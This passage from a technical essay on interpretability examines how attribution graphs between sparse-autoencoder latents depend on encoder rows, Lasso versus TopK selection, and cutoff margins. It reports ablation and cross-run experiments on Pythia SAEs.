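Here hᵢ and dᵢ are the earlier latent's coefficient and atom, wⱼ is the later latent's encoder row, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. The earlier latent adds hᵢdᵢ to the earlier activation. Multiplying by J gives the resulting change in the later activation, and multiplying that by wⱼ gives the change in the later latent's score. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same three factors for models that process both images and text.

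Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and replace the layers of neurons with transcoders. The edges into a latent then add up to its encoder score, apart from a bias. They do not account for the selection rule, which is applied to the score afterwards. In a graph between two ordinary SAEs, J also includes the derivative of the neurons between them, so the edges only approximate the change in the score.

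Suppose the four-atom dictionary belongs to the later SAE and an earlier latent adds (0, 0.1, 0) to the later activation. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, the edges into latents 1 to 4 are 0, 0.06, −0.06 and 0. We have already seen two other possible rows for latent 1. The row (1, −1.33, 0), which cancels interference from feature 2, gives an edge of −0.13 into latent 1. The row (0.38, 0.51, 0), which came from training data where features 1 and 2 always occur together, gives an edge of 0.05. The atom is d1 in all three cases, but depending on the row, the earlier latent seems to have no effect on latent 1, suppress it or promote it.

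### The derivative of the exact code

The encoder score wⱼ·y + cⱼ has derivative wⱼ with respect to the activation y, regardless of which other latents are active. An edge can still differ between prompts because J varies, but the encoder's contribution to it is always the same.

In the earlier formula for the Lasso coefficients on a fixed support S, the term with λ doesn't depend on y, so the derivative is

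∂h_S/∂y = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ

The derivative of the Lasso code with respect to the input is the pseudoinverse of the active atoms, with zeros for every inactive atom. Its rows change with the support. When d4 is also active, the row for d1 is (1, 0, 0), and the earlier latent's edge into latent 1 is 0. When d2 is active instead, the row is (1, −1.33, 0) and the edge is −0.13. To fit the (0, 0.1, 0) that the earlier latent adds, the Lasso then raises d2's coefficient by 0.17, and d1's coefficient falls because d2 overlaps with d1.

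These derivatives hold only while the support stays the same. Statisticians worked out when it does in order to count the effective parameters of a Lasso fit. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso*, proved that if the atoms are linearly independent, the coefficients are continuous in y and the support is constant in a small region around almost every y. Dossal, Kachour and colleagues (2011), in *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix*, extended the local result to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. They also found that the earlier proof excluded the wrong set of exceptional activations. In their counterexample, an inactive atom's inner product with the residual is exactly λ, so an arbitrarily small change in y can activate it. The set of such activations has zero volume, so the derivative exists almost everywhere.

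When there are more atoms than dimensions, the code is guaranteed to be continuous only under a further assumption. *LASSO reloaded* (2022) shows that a unique solution at one activation doesn't guarantee unique solutions nearby. Assuming the atoms are in general position is enough, because the solution is then unique for every activation.

With a one-pass encoder, at least under ReLU, all activations that give a latent the same nonzero coefficient lie on a flat surface perpendicular to that latent's encoder row. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) mapped the equivalent surfaces for sparse coding networks trained on natural images. The surfaces curved in nearly all the planes they examined, and the curvature grew with the number of atoms per dimension. SAEs usually have many atoms per dimension, so a fixed encoder row is probably a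 poor substitute for the derivative of the exact code.

### Which derivative belongs to the network?

The encoder's derivative describes how a score in the SAE changes, and the Lasso's describes how the best sparse description of the activation changes. Neither is necessarily part of the network's own computation, because the next layer applies its own weights to the activation. In the example, a neuron with weights d2 receives an extra 0.06 from the earlier latent, whichever atoms a solver would activate.

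In this respect a fixed encoder row resembles a neuron more than the Lasso does. It also lets researchers study the connection between two latents across many prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the addition of small numbers, whereas the Lasso gives no single connection to study. The Lasso's rows also get longer as active atoms overlap more, from 1.67 for two atoms with an inner product of 0.8 to 7.1 for two with an inner product of 0.99. An earlier latent can then have large edges of opposite sign into two near-duplicate latents, even though their combined effect is small.

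An SAE latent resembles a neuron but need not match one, because training chooses the encoder's rows to reconstruct activations and nothing in the loss ties them to the next layer's weights. Transcoders come closer, because they are trained to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons, but the match is still partial. Ameisen and colleagues compared one latent's influence on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first latent, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the real one, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers.

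### Jumps and bends

Edges describe small changes, but setting a latent to zero can be a large change. Doing so may change which later latents are active, and the selection rule then determines what happens to the coefficients.

Suppose the later activation is (1, 0.05, 0.5) and ablating the earlier latent removes (0, 0.1, 0), leaving (1, −0.05, 0.5). With the atoms as encoder rows, latent 2's score falls from 0.83 to 0.77 and latent 3's rises from 0.77 to 0.83, while the other two stay at 1 and 0.5. The last column gives the length of the change in the reconstruction, which can be compared with the change of 0.1 in the activation.

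| Method | Code before | Code after | Change in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | (1, 0.83, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.83, 0) | 1.00 |
| ReLU with bias −0.1 | (0.9, 0.73, 0.67, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.67, 0.73, 0.4) | 0.07 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | (0.88, 0.03, 0, 0.4) | (0.88, 0, 0.03, 0.4) | 0.03 |

Under TopK, latent 3 replaces latent 2, and each coefficient changes by 0.83 although its score moved by only 0.06. The Lasso makes the same swap between atoms, but d2's coefficient shrinks to zero before d3's starts to grow. ReLU coefficients are also continuous, since a score passes through zero as the latent switches on or off. The jump therefore comes from keeping the whole score of every selected latent, not from amortised inference as such. JumpReLU coefficients also jump, each by the latent's threshold.

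The usual attribution graph misses the swap because it keeps the same latents active as before the ablation and adds the predicted score changes to their coefficients. Here it predicts that latent 2's coefficient falls by 0.06 and nothing else changes.

### How often the selection changes

Li measured how often this happens in real SAEs, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. The SAEs in each pair are from consecutive layers, and each has 32,768 latents with 16 or 32 active per token. Li changed the earlier SAE's active latents one at a time at 512 token positions, multiplying each latent's coefficient by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, then recomputed the next layer and encoded the result with the later SAE.

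Li compares two predictions of the later code. The standard graph keeps the old selection, as above. The margin graph adds the predicted change to the score of every later latent, active or not, and reapplies the TopK rule. Both use the same Jacobian and encoder rows. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes in the code, divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. The table gives results for setting the earlier latent to zero. "Switching latents" are those that become active or inactive.

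| SAE pair | Ablations that change the selection | Switching latents' share of the squared change | Median error, standard graph | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
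| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4, ReLU | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

On the TopK pairs, the standard graph does only slightly better than predicting no change. On the ReLU pair, most ablations also switch latents on or off, but those latents carry little of the change because their coefficients pass through zero. This contrast is what we would expect from the continuity of ReLU, but the ReLU SAEs came from a different training library, so the rows of the table differ in more than the selection rule.

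Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its score must move to switch the latent on or off. Under TopK, an active latent's margin is its score minus the highest unselected score, and an inactive latent's margin is its score minus the lowest selected score, which makes it negative. If the competing score is negative, zero replaces it. In the example, latents 2 and 3 have margins of 0.06 and −0.06. On the public TopK pairs, the inactive latent closest to the cutoff was typically less than 0.02 away, so a very small change can activate it. For comparison, Pythia-70M's activations at layers 3 and 4 lie 12 to 13 units from their mean.

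Smaller interventions switch fewer latents. Multiplying the earlier coefficient by 0.9 changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases, and both graphs were accurate, with median errors of 0.02 or less. The standard graph is therefore accurate for small adjustments but inaccurate for the ablations that researchers usually run.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their graphs are limited by showing only active latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for known entities suppress latents for "can't answer". To explain why the model answers, one needs to know what kept the "can't answer" latents off, but the graphs omit those latents. Ameisen and colleagues suggested looking for inactive latents that a single ablation would switch on. Li counted such latents and found that they are common, at least for TopK SAEs on small models.

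Paraphrasing a text also moves latents across the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active. Of the active latents nearest the cutoff, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. For rare latents, the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. Some rare latents may represent the wording itself and so should drop out when it changes, but that wouldn't explain why distance from the cutoff predicts so well which latents drop out.

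### When the margin graph is exact

The margin graph makes no error if the part of the model between the two SAEs is affine along the intervention, meaning that the later activation changes in proportion to the change in the earlier one. The predicted scores are then the true scores, and applying the selection rule to them must give the true code. All its error therefore comes from curvature. Li bounds the error in a score by

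½ ‖wⱼ‖ L ‖v‖²

where v is the change made to the earlier activation and L limits how fast the Jacobian changes along it. The length of the encoder row appears here as well, so long rows amplify the error.

Tracking the inactive latents' scores is not enough, because under TopK whether a latent is active also depends on how the other latents' scores change. The top k therefore have to be selected again. Li tested a version that tracked the inactive latents' scores but compared each latent with the old cutoff. Over all three scaling factors on the pair at layers 3 and 4, its median error was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

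The margin graph's advantage shrinks when several latents change at once. On SAEs that Li trained, its error was 0.287 for two ablated latents and 0.458 for sixteen. On the public pair at layers 3 and 4, when all sixteen active latents were removed, the margin graph's error was 0.670 and the standard graph's was 0.631. Averaging the derivative over five points along the intervention, then selecting again, reduced the error to at most 0.124. Rerunning the block was also faster than using the margin graph, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, compared with 10.3.

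### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether more accurate coefficients give better predictions of the model's behaviour, using subject–verb agreement and the public pair at layers 3 and 4. Li wrote each prediction of the later code back into the model at layer 4, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and ran the rest of the model as usual. Li then measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form, in logits (the scores from which the model computes its output probabilities).

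| Code written into layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted change |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random extra latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| The later SAE's true code after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worst, worse even than predicting no effect, and failed the success criterion Li had set in advance. The true code did almost as badly, so errors in the margin graph's prediction of the code can't be the main problem.

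The errors have the same ordering in the four-atom example. The real activation changes by (0, −0.1, 0), but swapping latents 2 and 3 at a coefficient of 0.83 changes the reconstruction by (0, −1.00, 0), ten times as much. Inside the model, the reconstruction error changes by (0, 0.90, 0) at the same time and cancels the excess. If the reconstruction error keeps its old value, the full swap reaches the later layers. The standard graph's change of −0.06 d2 is off by 0.08, compared with 0.1 for no change and 0.90 for the swap.

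On the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction due to switching latents typically changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation. With an exact Lasso code, the reconstruction can't change more than the activation does. Dossal and colleagues show that for small changes in the activation, the Lasso's reconstruction moves by the projection of that change onto the span of the active atoms, and a projection never lengthens a vector. If the code is continuous, adding up small steps extends this bound to changes of any size. The code itself can still shift a lot between similar atoms, so this favours the solver's reconstruction but not necessarily its attributions.

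The same effect causes errors along paths through several layers. Li predicted codes two layers later by decoding the predicted change at the middle layer and passing it through the next block. The errors were 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Multiplying the derivatives of the two blocks without decoding in between gave an error of 0.053. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so those graphs also omit any effect that an earlier latent has by changing a later reconstruction error.

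These results come from one task and one pair of SAEs, and a better code couldn't improve the test result unless the reconstruction error was also updated. I read them more as a warning against using decoded switches to predict outputs than as evidence that the standard graph finds better circuits.

### Predicting the encoder is not the same as checking it

Li's coefficient errors measure how well a graph predicts the output of the later SAE's encoder, not how far that output is from the Lasso code or the true features. A graph with zero error would predict the output perfectly, including the encoder's mistakes.

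In the example, the margin graph correctly predicts that ablating the earlier latent switches latent 2 off and latent 3 on, each at 0.83. The Lasso gives both a coefficient of at most 0.03 and keeps d4 active, which TopK never selects. A researcher who trusted the margin graph would therefore report a strong effect on two concepts that are barely present. Measuring this error would require solving for the later code before and after the intervention, with the same dictionary, and comparing the change with the encoder's. Li doesn't do this, so the amortisation gap in attribution between layers is still unknown for these SAEs, whether measured against the Lasso or the true features.

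### Graphs from different training runs

If attribution graphs described the network alone, two SAEs trained from different random starts should give equivalent graphs. Li trained six pairs on Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents and 32 active, that differed in their random start and data order. To compare two runs, Li wrote each atom of run A as a non-negative combination of up to 32 atoms of run B, and did the same for the encoder rows. If the combinations were exact, D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B, where E is the encoder matrix. Writing W for the matrix of edges before multiplying by coefficients, it would follow that

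W_A = E_A J D_A = N (E_B J D_B) M = N W_B M

One run's graph could then be computed from the other's, without matching latents one to one.

The combinations reproduced 57% of the squared size of the whole graph, compared with 22% for a one-to-one matching. On the part of the graph that belongs to run A's active latents, they reproduced 85% when run B could use all its latents, but 47% when it could use only those active in its own code. Most of this drop came from latents just below run B's cutoff. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of the drop, while restoring a random tenth reversed 11%.

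So the two runs' encoder rows and atoms contain much of the same information about how one layer affects the next, but TopK selects different parts of it in each run. Even two runs with the same random initialization but a different order of training data reproduced only 51% of each other's graphs between active latents. Comparing published graphs would therefore tend to exaggerate how much the underlying SAEs differ.
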